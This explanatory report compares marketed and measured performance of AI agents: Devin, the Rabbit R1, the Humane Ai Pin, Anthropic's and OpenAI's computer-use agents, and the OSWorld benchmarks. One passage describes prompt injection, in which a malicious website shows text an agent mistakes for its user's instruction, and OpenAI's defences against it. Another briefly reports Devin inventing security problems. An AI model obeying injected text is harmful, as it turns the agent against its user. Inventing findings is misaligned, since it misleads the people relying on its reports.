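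Both teams were also new to Devin and might have written better requests with practice. They tested the version on sale around the end of 2024 and did not repeat the tasks from scratch, so their results are weak evidence about its reliability.

Despite these limits, the tests are good evidence against the launch promise. Even if Devin's true success rate were 30%, near the top of the plausible range, it would still fail more than two tasks in three. The combined result of 13% is very close to Cognition's own SWE-bench score. This is partly a coincidence, since the tasks were different and the product had changed. But customers who took that score seriously had a better idea of what to expect than those who believed the title "AI software engineer". Devin was not a software engineer in March 2024 or when it went on general sale.

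### Did maintainers accept more of its work later?

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that a maintainer merges or rejects. Coding agents do the same, so their record in public projects can be studied. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests by five agents, including 24,893 from Devin's own GitHub account. Their collection of Devin's requests began on 24 December 2024, around the time of the two tests. They found that, within popular projects, maintainers accepted the agents' work less often than people's, although the agents' changes tended to be structurally simpler.

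However, Devin's acceptance rate was rising. In a sample of 7,156 pull requests from this collection, Devin was the only one of the five agents whose rate rose consistently, by 0.77% per week over 32 weeks in roughly the first half of 2025. That would be a substantial improvement whether the figure means percentage points (a total rise of about 25 points) or growth relative to each previous week (a final rate about 28% above the starting one).

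Part of the rise might have come from a change in the kind of work. Across the five agents, maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. If users learned to give Devin more documentation work and fewer features, its acceptance rate would have risen even if Devin had not improved. At these average rates, a complete switch from features to documentation would add 16 points, so this alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 25. The agent also makes a large difference. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates from 83% for OpenAI's Codex to 45% for GitHub Copilot.

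Users may also have become better at working with agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) argues that teams learn to write clearer instructions, judge the code they get back, and fit it into their routines. This benefits the teams, but it would not help a new customer on the first day. A few teams may also have a large effect on Devin's figures. In the popular projects that Li, Zhang and Hassan examined, Devin's 2,729 requests came from only 130 projects, while a similar number from Codex came from 467.

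Acceptance rates also differ from success rates. They leave out tasks on which the agent got stuck and submitted nothing, and they count a pull request as accepted even if a person repaired it first, however long the repair took. Suppose Devin had opened pull requests for six of the ten tasks at Liquid AI, and the engineer had merged two, the one Devin finished and the one a person had to complete. The acceptance rate would be 33%, although Devin finished only one task in ten. Maintainers may also merge code whose faults are discovered months later.

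### What Cognition's revenue shows

Cognition's business has grown very quickly. TechCrunch's *Cognition’s Scott Wu says AI coding agents shouldn’t replace humans* (2026) reported that the company raised $1 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $26 billion. *Do it all with Devin* (Cognition, 2026) announced a valuation of $48 billion on 8 September, and *Cognition at $78B* (Cognition, 2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $78 billion by 3 December. Over the same months, its annualised revenue rose from $492 million to almost $900 million and then to more than $1.4 billion. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12, so Cognition has not necessarily earned that much in any year.

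The valuation is weak evidence about the product, because investors had already valued Cognition at $2 billion when hardly anyone outside the company could test Devin. Revenue is better evidence because it comes from customers. Cognition says Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. Cognition's other customers include Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and NASA. Companies with their own programmers can see whether an agent's code works, and they have many other agents to choose from. They are very unlikely to have almost tripled their spending in seven months on a product that failed at six tasks in seven.

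But revenue does not measure how often an agent succeeds. Customers who pay for usage also pay for failed attempts, as the Liquid AI engineer did. Customers also learn which jobs an agent handles well and stop giving it the others, so they may be satisfied with an agent that would fail at most of their company's work. Sales can also grow while a company loses money on them. The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported in August 2026 that Cognition was spending its cash quickly.

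Cognition also reported that Devin's merged pull requests per day had risen by 95% since September. This figure doesn't account for the number of attempts. If customers gave Devin twice as many tasks, its merged requests would double even if its success rate stayed the same.

#### Windsurf, better models and narrower work

Some of the revenue may come from a different product. In July 2025 Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, after Google had hired away Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff, according to the Wikipedia article *Cognition AI*. Cognition's announcements of September and December 2026 each give one revenue figure for the whole company, and neither mentions Windsurf. The purchase must have added customers in 2025. The increase of more than $900 million between May and December 2026 began about ten months after the purchase, so the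 purchase cannot by itself explain it, although Cognition may also have sold more to the customers it gained.

Better models probably explain more of Devin's recent growth. Cognition says it chooses and combines the models best suited to the work, including its own, so Devin can improve whenever another company releases a stronger one. Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* credits Cognition's adoption of the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 with a 3.5-fold increase in pull requests merged per week. Anthropic was advertising its own model, and the figure is again for the number of pull requests merged, not the share. Sonnet 3.6 also came out in October 2024, so the version of Devin that disappointed Answer.AI may already have included it. The much stronger models of 2026 are a likelier cause of the recent growth.

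Customers also found narrower uses for Devin than the launch had suggested. According to the December 2024 Forbes profile, the payments company Ramp used it to write tests and remove dead code, the database company MongoDB to update outdated code, and the Brazilian bank Nubank to update its code repositories. Such jobs recur in similar form, and programmers can often check the results automatically. A company can therefore learn how to describe them and what tends to go wrong, which makes the results much less unpredictable than those Answer.AI got from its 20 different tasks.

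Cognition has since broadened its claims again. In December 2026 it described a Devin Bot that can look after an entire area of a company's software "the way an engineering team would". It also said about a fifth of Devin sessions involved security work, the kind of task on which Devin had invented problems when Answer.AI used it. Wu has described a more modest ambition, telling TechCrunch in May 2026, "We've never thought about it as replacing humans." The launch post partly supports this, since it said Devin would free engineers for more interesting problems. But it also invited readers to "Hire Devin" for engineering work, and many understandably took the job title literally.

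### The missing repeat

Rerunning the early tests would show more directly how much Devin has improved. Answer.AI described its 20 tasks in enough detail to reconstruct many of them, but nobody appears to have published results for them on a current version. OraCore's *I Tested Devin on 10 Tasks. It Finished 3* reports a different test, in which a reviewer gave Devin bug fixes, migrations, new features and an architecture task. OraCore compares the result with the SWE-bench score from March 2024, but that score is weak evidence about a product whose models have changed many times, and ten tasks are too few to show a trend.

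A useful rerun of Answer.AI's test would give Devin each task several times and include some impossible tasks, to see whether it now reports the obstacle. It would also record how many minutes a person spends on each attempt, because the testers found the failures less frustrating than the time they lost trying to fix them.

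## Why did the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin fail?

Humane and rabbit sold agents to the general public in gadgets meant to be carried all day, whereas Cognition sold Devin to companies whose programmers could check its work. Reviewers panned both gadgets in the spring of 2024, partly for the AI but also for the batteries, Humane's projector, and the idea of carrying a second device.

### The Ai Pin

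Humane wanted the Ai Pin to take over much of what people do with a phone. Owners spoke to it instead of opening apps, and it could project images onto their hands. It used several AI models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to handle requests. The device cost $699 plus $24 a month, or $987 for the first year.

*The downfall of AI startup Humane* (Lazzaro, 2025) collects complaints that the Pin often failed to complete tasks or answer questions, and was very slow when it succeeded. Owners also reported wrong information, poor battery life and a low-resolution projector. Humane told them to stop using the charging case because it might be a fire hazard. Marques Brownlee, a well-known YouTube reviewer, called the Pin "the worst product I've ever reviewed". David Pierce of The Verge tested it for two weeks and could not think of anyone who should buy it. In the months after launch, daily returns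 outnumbered daily sales.

### The R1

The R1 cost $199 with no subscription, although using it away from Wi-Fi required a mobile data plan. In its launch text, rabbit promised that the device could research and book a trip, or fill an online grocery cart and pay for it, with a battery that would last all day. According to Laptop Mag's *This cute AI gadget was one of the biggest tech failures*, founder Jesse Lyu used it to play music, order and change an Uber ride, and order a pizza in a few minutes of his launch presentation. The first 10,000 units sold out that day.

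Customers received the first R1s in late April 2024, about a month later than planned. rabbit had said that its system would know "the most popular apps" at launch, but the device worked with only four services: Spotify for music, Uber for rides, DoorDash for food and Midjourney for generating images. It could not book a flight or a hotel. Meyer (2024) reported in *You don't need an AI assistant in a box* that the battery lasted about four hours.

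The R1 also made mistakes with the services it did support. Pierce asked for Beyoncé's new album and got a lullaby version of one of her old songs. Lazzaro (2024), in *You'll probably need to learn a new acronym*, reports that other users complained the R1 had ordered the wrong meal or sent it to the wrong place. Siegler, in *No Rabbit Out of the Hat*, quotes more of Pierce's review. The R1's camera system identified a red dog toy as a stress ball, then a tomato, then a red pepper that was safe to eat. The device at first gave the weather for a place thousands of miles away, and it sometimes froze while playing a song, so Pierce could not pause it.

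Pierce did like the voice recorder and the web search, which another company, Perplexity, supplied. Neither feature required the R1 to operate an app. As with AutoGPT, the evidence is mostly individual incidents. The reviewers did not count attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate for either device.

### What was the large action model?

rabbit attributed the R1's abilities to a "large action model", or LAM. The company said that this model learned by demonstration. It would observe a person using an app and then reproduce the process, even if the app's layout later changed. When an owner made a request, the model would work out what the owner wanted, open the app on a computer in rabbit's cloud, and operate the app as a person would.

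Software usually connects to a service through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that the service's owner provides for other programs. Programmers have to build each connection separately. If the large action model (LAM) had worked as rabbit described, the company could have added almost any app by demonstrating how to use it.

The term "large action model" (LAM) was vague from the start. Lazzaro described LAMs as an emerging type of model that turns a language model into an agent, and reported that Microsoft and Salesforce were also working on them. Forrester's analysts wrote in *rabbit's r1 Personal AI Device (PAD)* that they were "not sure what that actually is".

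#### What outsiders found

In Android Authority's *Rabbit R1, a thing that should just be an app* (2024), journalists installed the R1's software on an ordinary Google phone and asked the assistant a question. Lyu replied that the R1 was "not an Android app", and that an unofficial copy could not reach rabbit's services without the company's heavily customised version of Android. A few days later, Android Authority's *No, you don't need a 'very bespoke AOSP'* (2024) showed that a copy could reach them from an unmodified Xiaomi phone, which a reporter used to identify objects, play music from Spotify and record voice notes. The R1's firmware also turned out to differ little from the chip maker's version.

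These tests showed that the R1's functions did not need special hardware, but they could not show whether a large action model (LAM) existed, because rabbit had always said that the model ran in its cloud. Android Authority (2024) reported on 9 May that three software developers had then examined the servers and claimed to have found no LAM running there. The developers also ran the video game Doom on the servers.

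Rabbit responded in *on Playwright*. Playwright is a tool that lets programs control a web browser, often to test websites. According to rabbit, the LAM sent its commands through Playwright from separate, closed servers. Rabbit said each customer's browser ran in an isolated container, where it had put very little code because it expected customers to be able to get in. If this is true, the developers had looked in a place where the model would never have been. Similarly, Gizmodo reported that a security firm hired by rabbit reached the Playwright scripts central to the R1's systems but not the source code.

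#### What rabbit later admitted

In the same reply, rabbit described neural systems as general but "slow, and unstable", and systems of fixed rules as rigid but stable and efficient. It added that fixed rules could help run most functions of most consumer apps. Later in 2024, rabbit wrote in *LAM playground* that it had built the first LAM for a specific set of services, and that technical limitations had made it hard to add more.

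The replacement, also called LAM playground, was a new design that could attempt tasks on any website. rabbit based it on WebVoyager, an agent outside researchers published in 2024. It worked from a screenshot and the page's source code, like other agents that operate ordinary screens.

The R1 clearly shipped without the ability that was supposed to make its large action model (LAM) special, which was learning any app from a demonstration. A system that could do that would have supported far more than four services after several months of preparation. Nobody outside the company has proved, however, that the R1 shipped without a LAM at all. Customers also made little use of the four services. Some weeks after the launch, rabbit had handled just over 40,000 LAM requests for "tens of thousands of customers", or only a few each.

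### Which faults would a better agent have cured?

An agent that understood every request and could operate any app without mistakes would have fixed only some of the faults reported in the Rabbit R1 and the Humane AI Pin.

| Fault | Device | Would a perfect agent have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Both | Yes |
| Failed or mistaken tasks | Both | Yes |
| Only four supported services | R1 | Yes |
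| No timers or calendar events, frozen controls | R1 | No, these needed ordinary programming |
| Short battery life | Both | No |
| Slow responses | Pin | Probably not |
| Poor projector, unsafe charging case | Pin | No |
| A phone already does the job | Both | No |

Two of these entries are debatable. A faster model would have shortened the Pin's delays, but a more capable agent might not have, because such agents often take more steps. General agents were also slow in 2024, as rabbit pointed out. The R1's battery life was partly a software problem. According to rabbit's release timeline, *building in public*, an update one week after the first deliveries improved battery performance by up to five times. That update was unrelated to how well the agent worked.

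The most important problem for both products was that people already had phones. Meyer argued that phones had succeeded by absorbing other gadgets, such as cameras and wallets, and that phone makers were already adding better assistants. A separate device had to be bought, charged and carried, and it did less than a phone. Android Authority's tests showed that a phone could even run the R1's own software. A perfect agent would have given few people a reason to buy an R1 or a Pin, because it could have been an excellent phone app instead.

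The Pin's failure is weak evidence about AI capability, because the device would have been expensive, with a poor projector and a short battery life, whatever agent it contained. The R1's failure is better evidence, because rabbit mainly promised that the device would operate apps, and it mostly could not. But rabbit was a small company using a system built for particular services, so the R1's results provide little evidence of what the best agents of early 2024 could do.

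A later explanation from rabbit suggests that no company could have kept the promise rabbit made at its January launch at that time. The company said a web agent needs planning, which is predicting the steps on a website it may never have seen, and grounding, which is finding and using the right button or text box. It said both were still difficult for the most advanced systems in late 2024. This was a convenient excuse, but it also amounts to an admission that the launch had promised too much.

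Both devices failed at short tasks. Identifying a dog toy takes one answer, and playing an album takes a few actions. Agents that fail at tasks this short will fail at long ones too, but we cannot tell from these failures whether length itself is a problem.

### Why the companies shipped early

Humane was founded in 2018 and spent years on the Pin. Lazzaro argues that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 turned AI from a research field into a commercial race, with new models appearing every few weeks. AI products were also very expensive to develop and run, which put start-ups under pressure to start selling. In Lazzaro's view, Humane worked too slowly and ran out of time. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's explanation, and the article quotes nobody from Humane.

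Lyu described the same pressure at rabbit in an interview with Lazzaro (2024), in *The Rabbit R1 is an example*. Lyu said that the company didn't have a technology giant's money and that moving fast was "the only way that we can stay in competition". Lyu also argued that AI models are too unpredictable for a company to find every problem before release.

These pressures explain why the devices came out when they did but do not excuse how the companies sold them. Either company could have offered a cheap trial version and listed its weaknesses, as Anthropic did with computer use later that year. Brownlee's main complaint about the R1, which Meyer quotes, was that customers had to pay full price for a product that was "borderline nonfunctional" compared with its promises.

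### The end of the Pin

Humane had sold only about 10,000 Pins by June 2024, compared with Rabbit's 130,000 R1s, according to Forbes figures repeated by Laptop Mag. In October, Humane cut the Pin's price to $499 but kept the monthly fee.

In February 2025 HP agreed to buy Humane's assets, and Humane's staff joined a new AI lab there. Engadget's *Rabbit plots its redemption arc* gives the price as $116 million and Lazzaro as $166 million. Both figures are well below the more than $240 million investors had put in. The Pins stopped working on 28 February, less than a year after the first customers received them, and Humane deleted any photos and notes that owners had not downloaded.

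### The R1 after its launch

The teaching feature that rabbit had promised for "the near future" arrived in November 2024. In teach mode, a user described a process click by click on a computer, then transferred the lesson to the R1. Teaching it to write a tweet meant telling it to click the icon that opens the text box, click inside the box, and type the text, which Lazzaro found far more work than writing the tweet on a phone. The feature also fell short of what rabbit had described in January, when the LAM was supposed to learn by watching. Forrester had predicted that most users would find teaching too complicated, and that it would be worthwhile only for tasks they repeated often.

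rabbit planned a store where users could sell their lessons, but gave no date for it. This time the company did label the feature "experimental" and warned that its output could be unpredictable.

The R1 improved a great deal in 2025, as better AI fixed many of its agent's faults. Engadget's reviewer, who had used the original software, found the new rabbitOS 2 significantly better. Its main feature, Creations, let owners describe a small app and have an agent write it. The reviewer made a working guitar tuner in about five minutes. But the R1 still had to compete with the phone, and Lyu admitted to Engadget that the biggest barrier remained that "no one wants to carry around two devices."

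In September 2026 Rabbit released rabbit OS3, an agent that people can use from a browser, a messaging app or an R1. It uses programs and files on computers they already own. For example, a user could send a message from a phone asking it to update a spreadsheet on a computer at home. Users choose and pay for the underlying AI model, so OS3's abilities depend heavily on other companies' models.

By then rabbit had stopped making the R1, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). It was selling the remaining stock and had no plans for an R2, but was preparing a different device for programming with AI. Lyu still called the R1 a business success, with more than 100,000 units shipped, fewer than 5% returned, and a gross margin of 45% to 50%. At full price, 100,000 units would have brought in about $20 million, with a gross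 profit of up to $10 million, which is modest for a company that had raised about $60 million. Some employees went on strike over unpaid wages in 2025, so a lack of money may also have contributed to the move away from hardware.

Auton AI News claimed in *Why AI Hardware Startups Are Finally Retiring After a $1.2B* that rabbit had retired the R1 and replaced it with a phone app costing $20 a month. The company's own pages do not support this. Its timeline mentions neither the retirement nor the app, and OS3 has no monthly fee. Downes (2026), in *rabbit r1*, quoted the company offering the device for $199 in late September, and rabbit's product page presents it as a way to use OS3. On the same page, the company warns that it cannot guarantee accurate or reliable output.

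## How well did the first computer-use agents work?

Anthropic in October 2024 and OpenAI in January 2025 released agents meant to operate almost any program or website, as rabbit had promised the R1 would. The agents worked from screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. Unlike rabbit, both companies published how often their agents failed.

### From screenshot to click, and what goes wrong

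Even a small job takes many rounds of screenshot and action. Adding milk to an online grocery order may take half a dozen. The agent has to find the search box in one screenshot, click on it, and check in the next that the cursor is there before it types "milk".

The model gives the position of each click in pixels, the dots that make up the picture. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude counts how far across and down the cursor must move, and that models have difficulty with mouse commands unless they are trained to count accurately. Even with an accurate count, a click can miss if the picture has been resized. Anthropic's servers shrink large screenshots before the model sees them, according to *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*. The limit for the Claude 4.6 models was 1.15 million pixels. A common screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about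 2.07 million, so the servers would shrink its picture to about 1430 by 804. A button 1,600 pixels from the left edge would then appear at about 1,190, and a scaffold that did not convert the number back would click about 400 pixels too far left.

Claude also saw nothing between one screenshot and the next, and Anthropic warned that it could miss a notification that appeared only briefly. Other errors were harder to explain. While Anthropic's staff were filming the launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. On another occasion, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

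OpenAI reported that its agent often resorted to trial and error on interfaces that rarely appeared in its training, and that it edited text imprecisely. When asked to enter and format a short text in an online HTML editor, it succeeded in 4 out of 10 attempts. It succeeded in all 10 attempts at entering a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app, where the task mostly involved repeating one simple action.

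Because the agent reads everything on the screen, a malicious website can display text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI said its model had recognised all but one of the prompt injection cases in an early internal test. The company also added a second model to pause the agent if the screen looked suspicious.

OpenAI deliberately limited what its agent, Operator, could do alone. Operator asked the user to take over for login details and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. It asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, declined banking transactions, and worked on email sites only while the user watched. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI's safety report gave an error rate of 13% on standard tasks and a 5% rate of serious errors, such as emailing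 the wrong person. Confirmations reduced both by about 90%, which would leave 1.3% and 0.5%. This large gain in safety depends on the user being there to answer.

### What the two companies promised and disclosed

Anthropic wrote that developers could direct Claude to use computers "the way people do". It named six companies, including Cognition and DoorDash, that had begun to explore tasks requiring dozens or even hundreds of steps, but did not report how many of those tasks succeeded. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, when it worked from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. Claude scored 22.0% when allowed more steps. Anthropic also wrote that people generally score 70–75% and that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

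The release was also hard for ordinary customers to misuse or misunderstand because it was a tool for programmers. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explains that Anthropic did not provide the computer, so developers had to set one up and send Claude screenshots of it.

Operator, by contrast, was a finished website that subscribers could open and use. OpenAI published scores on three tests of the model behind it:

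| Test | Operator's model | Best earlier agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 87.0% | not given |

The improvement on OSWorld was very large for three months' work across the industry. On the two web tests, Operator's model did little or no better than the best earlier agents, but those were specialised for browsing, while Operator's model used only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The best earlier agents that used the same general approach had scored 36.2% and 56.0% on these tests.

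### Why one system scored 38%, 58% and 87%

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that examined every OSWorld task, the test gives the agent an instruction and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, running Linux. A typical instruction is to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. When the agent stops, a program checks whether the machine is in the required final state. The method does not matter, so an agent can edit a spreadsheet by writing code instead of clicking on each cell. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes these only by stating that they cannot be done.

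The median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% take more than 20. The tasks span image editors, spreadsheets, email and combinations of programs. Many of the instructions are ambiguous. For example, an instruction to "align" a text box to the right could mean moving the box or the words inside it.

The WebArena and WebVoyager benchmarks require only a browser. WebArena uses private copies of sites such as shops and forums, while WebVoyager uses live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple and said that its model still trailed people on more complex tests like WebArena. By January 2025, the best agents' WebVoyager scores were too close to tell them apart. The benchmark shares its name with the agent that rabbit adopted for LAM playground.

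The three scores therefore differ mainly because the tasks do. A customer who wanted simple information from a well-known website could reasonably expect a success rate near the WebVoyager score. Operator could not leave its browser, but if it could have, a customer who wanted help with desktop software could have expected a rate nearer the OSWorld score. OSWorld also tested unsupervised work. In an example OpenAI published, the agent was told in its prompt that it had full authority to act and that nobody would be watching. The product sold to subscribers asked for help much more often, so the OSWorld score could not show how safe or convenient it was.

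OSWorld's checking program is also sometimes wrong. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the agent is told to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet at 260%, and the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. In another, the agent is told to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, and the checker fails it unless it sets both times to noon, which the instruction never mentions. Errors at this rate could shift a score by several points, but they cannot explain the 34-point gap between Operator's model and people who took the same test.

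### What early users found

In the first week after Operator's launch, Mowshowitz collected reports from people who had tried it. Dean Ball asked it to book an Amtrak train, and it failed. Other users replied that they often failed on Amtrak's website themselves. Olivia Moore gave it a photograph of a bill, and it handled everything except entering the card details. It also made a restaurant reservation for her, though it apparently didn't confirm that the table was available before proposing the plan.

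A developer known as Sully found that OpenAI's Operator often missed buttons by a few pixels, and that writing a script for a job was ten times faster than watching the agent do it. Demonstration videos ran at four times normal speed. Sully was impressed that OpenAI had released Operator to so many people at once, but had used it once and had no plans for it. Another user got much better results by having o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, write step-by-step instructions for Operator to follow. This suggests that poor planning limited the agent at least as much as inaccurate clicking.

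The harshest report came from a group at MIT. Qin (2025), in *Failure Modes of OpenAI Operator*, describes five tasks, all of which Operator failed:

- In the first, it had to find an image, lower its brightness by 20% and raise its contrast by 15%, and it entered a wrong number.
- Two others, creating a glowing blue layer in an image editor and designing an electronic filter, failed because it did not know how to use the online tools.
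- In the remaining two, it could not find a numbered mathematics problem, one on a university website and one in a book of 3,000 calculus problems.

Qin wrote that the group had not picked out bad cases, and attributed the failures to a lack of training data for computer-use agents. But the group was working with data vendors to collect that kind of data and was building its own benchmark for such agents, so it stood to gain if OpenAI's agent looked badly trained. The group published recordings of most of the attempts, so readers could check that the failures were real, but not that the tasks were typical.

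Five tasks are also very few. If Operator succeeded at 38.1% of such tasks, its rate on OSWorld, it would fail five in a row about 9% of the time (0.619⁵). At its WebArena rate of 58.1%, the chance would be about 1%. Failing all five tasks is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true success rate up to 52%. Qin's result is therefore poor evidence that Operator was worse than OpenAI had said. It is more useful for showing where the agent was weak, since three of the five tasks required online tools of the kind OpenAI had already listed as a problem.

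Qin and Sully disagreed about how accurately Operator located things on the screen. Qin thought it located them very well but did not understand how to interact with them. Both could be right, because a click that lands a few pixels off would miss a small button but still hit a large one.

### Did the previews underdeliver?

Anthropic's preview performed as the company had said it would. In its launch post, Anthropic disclosed that Claude failed more than five in six OSWorld tasks and which ordinary movements it struggled with. The post also described the feature as a way to use computers as people do, which was generous given the score but accurate about the method.

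OpenAI's case is less clear-cut, because Operator met the expectations set by its technical post but fell short of its advertising. The post was unusually open, with benchmark scores, human scores and a table of OpenAI's own trials that included failures. One request in that table, to find an energy-efficient townhouse in Seattle with enough bedrooms at the right price and size, succeeded only 3 times in 10. But OpenAI had also told subscribers that Operator would "handle the rest", and an agent that paused for logins, orders and emails could not handle much alone, even when it worked perfectly.

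Operator's requests for confirmation also weakened the case for using it. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that checking every item in a finished grocery cart is more tiring than filling the cart, because the shopper has to look for someone else's mistakes. Mowshowitz expected people to check less closely as they came to trust the agent, and thought Operator was still mostly at the stage where a person could use it but "it's easier not to use it".

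The economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access to Operator, predicted that within a year many people would be using an updated version for many ordinary tasks. Andrej Karpathy, more cautiously, spoke of a coming decade of agents. Twenty months after Operator's launch, however, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work. The agents' abilities had improved much faster than their popularity.

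### From 15% to 86% on OSWorld

| Date | Model | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | 38.1% |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 61% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The autumn 2025 figure comes from AIgazine. The February 2026 figure comes from VibeCodeHQ, which noted that it matched the human score of 72.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives the result for Claude Fable 5, from a single run of up to 100 steps per task, without special tools for writing code. The full leaderboard also admits agents with such tools, and its highest score was 90.2%.

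These scores come from more than one version of OSWorld. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which built the test, spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024, but users still reported about 300 problems. In July 2025 the lab revised most of the instructions and most of the programs that check the agents' work, and it has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. Repairing a broken task can raise an agent's score even if the agent has not improved.

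The repairs can account for only part of the rise. People completed 72.4% of the original tasks, so at most about 28% were impossible as written. Even if the lab had repaired all of those and agents had then solved them, this would explain only 28 of the 64 points between Claude's 22.0% in 2024 and Claude Fable 5's 86.0%. Clearer instructions may also have made some other tasks easier, but most of the improvement is probably real.

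It is less certain which skills improved. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling the computer, and could replace much of the clicking with code in another 30%. Some of the gain may therefore reflect better programming, at which models were improving quickly anyway. The difference hardly matters to a user who only wants a finished spreadsheet, but better programming is less useful for software that can only be operated through its on-screen interface, such as an old company system.

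Passing the human score of 72.4% does not mean that an agent can replace an office worker. College students set that score, and some were probably using programs such as the image editor GIMP for the first time. Their median task took two minutes. Epoch AI concluded that an agent with a near-perfect score could be relied on for simple jobs like adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI's launch advertising had promised roughly that for the browser in January 2025, and agents reached it on the desktop about a year and a half later.

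### A harder test

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a benchmark with 108 much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) estimates that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original benchmark. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an outdated company website. It must read the policy, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email changes what it should claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in one of the documents and ask the user about it, because only the user can resolve it. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

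Agents that scored around 80% on the old test finished few of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of those tested in June, completed 20.6%. It could send several actions at once instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each, which cut the rounds per task from about 190 to 103 and slightly improved its results. Its attempts cost about $72 each on average, or about $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 was cheaper, at about $25 per attempt and just under $200 per completed task, but finished only 13.0%.

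The kinds of failure had also changed since 2024. The agents forgot conditions stated at the start, overlooked messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They rarely had trouble clicking, typing or writing code. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. The most capable agents finished 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

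#### Partial credit and finished work

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have an average of 27 checkpoints, such as whether an expense claim has the correct amount or the right document attached. One score, the partial score, is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. The other, which Epoch AI prefers to report, is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. If a task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that got only the amount wrong would earn 96% partial credit, but the company would still pay the wrong sum.

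OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model earned a partial-credit score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra's score isn't comparable to the nearly identical human score on the original OSWorld, because it includes credit for partly completed tasks and covers different tasks, limited to those that work without internet access. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks Astra finished.

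Other developers have published both scores. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the test, and Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* list the following:

| Agent | Partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's developers |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI |
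| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not published | OpenAI, offline tasks only |

The rows come from different releases of the test, so small differences mean little. Results for the same model can also vary widely. Steel.dev gives much lower figures for another Snorkel run of Claude Opus 5, with 68.3% partial credit and 31.4% of tasks completed. Still, agents with 67–78% partial credit completed only 28–44% of their tasks. Higher partial credit didn't always mean more completed tasks either, as Simular's agent earned more partial credit than Meta's but completed fewer tasks. Simular reported a low cost of $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task, a sixth of the figure for Claude Opus 4.8.

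The number of steps allowed can matter as much as the model. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 earned 20.3% partial credit with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 earned 46.7% with 150 steps and gained less than three points with 500.

Speed has clearly improved. At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Forty minutes is less than half the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs for the median task, so the claim is plausible for time at the keyboard. But the 40-minute figure comes from a simulation and includes failed attempts, which someone then has to identify.

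### The newest scores

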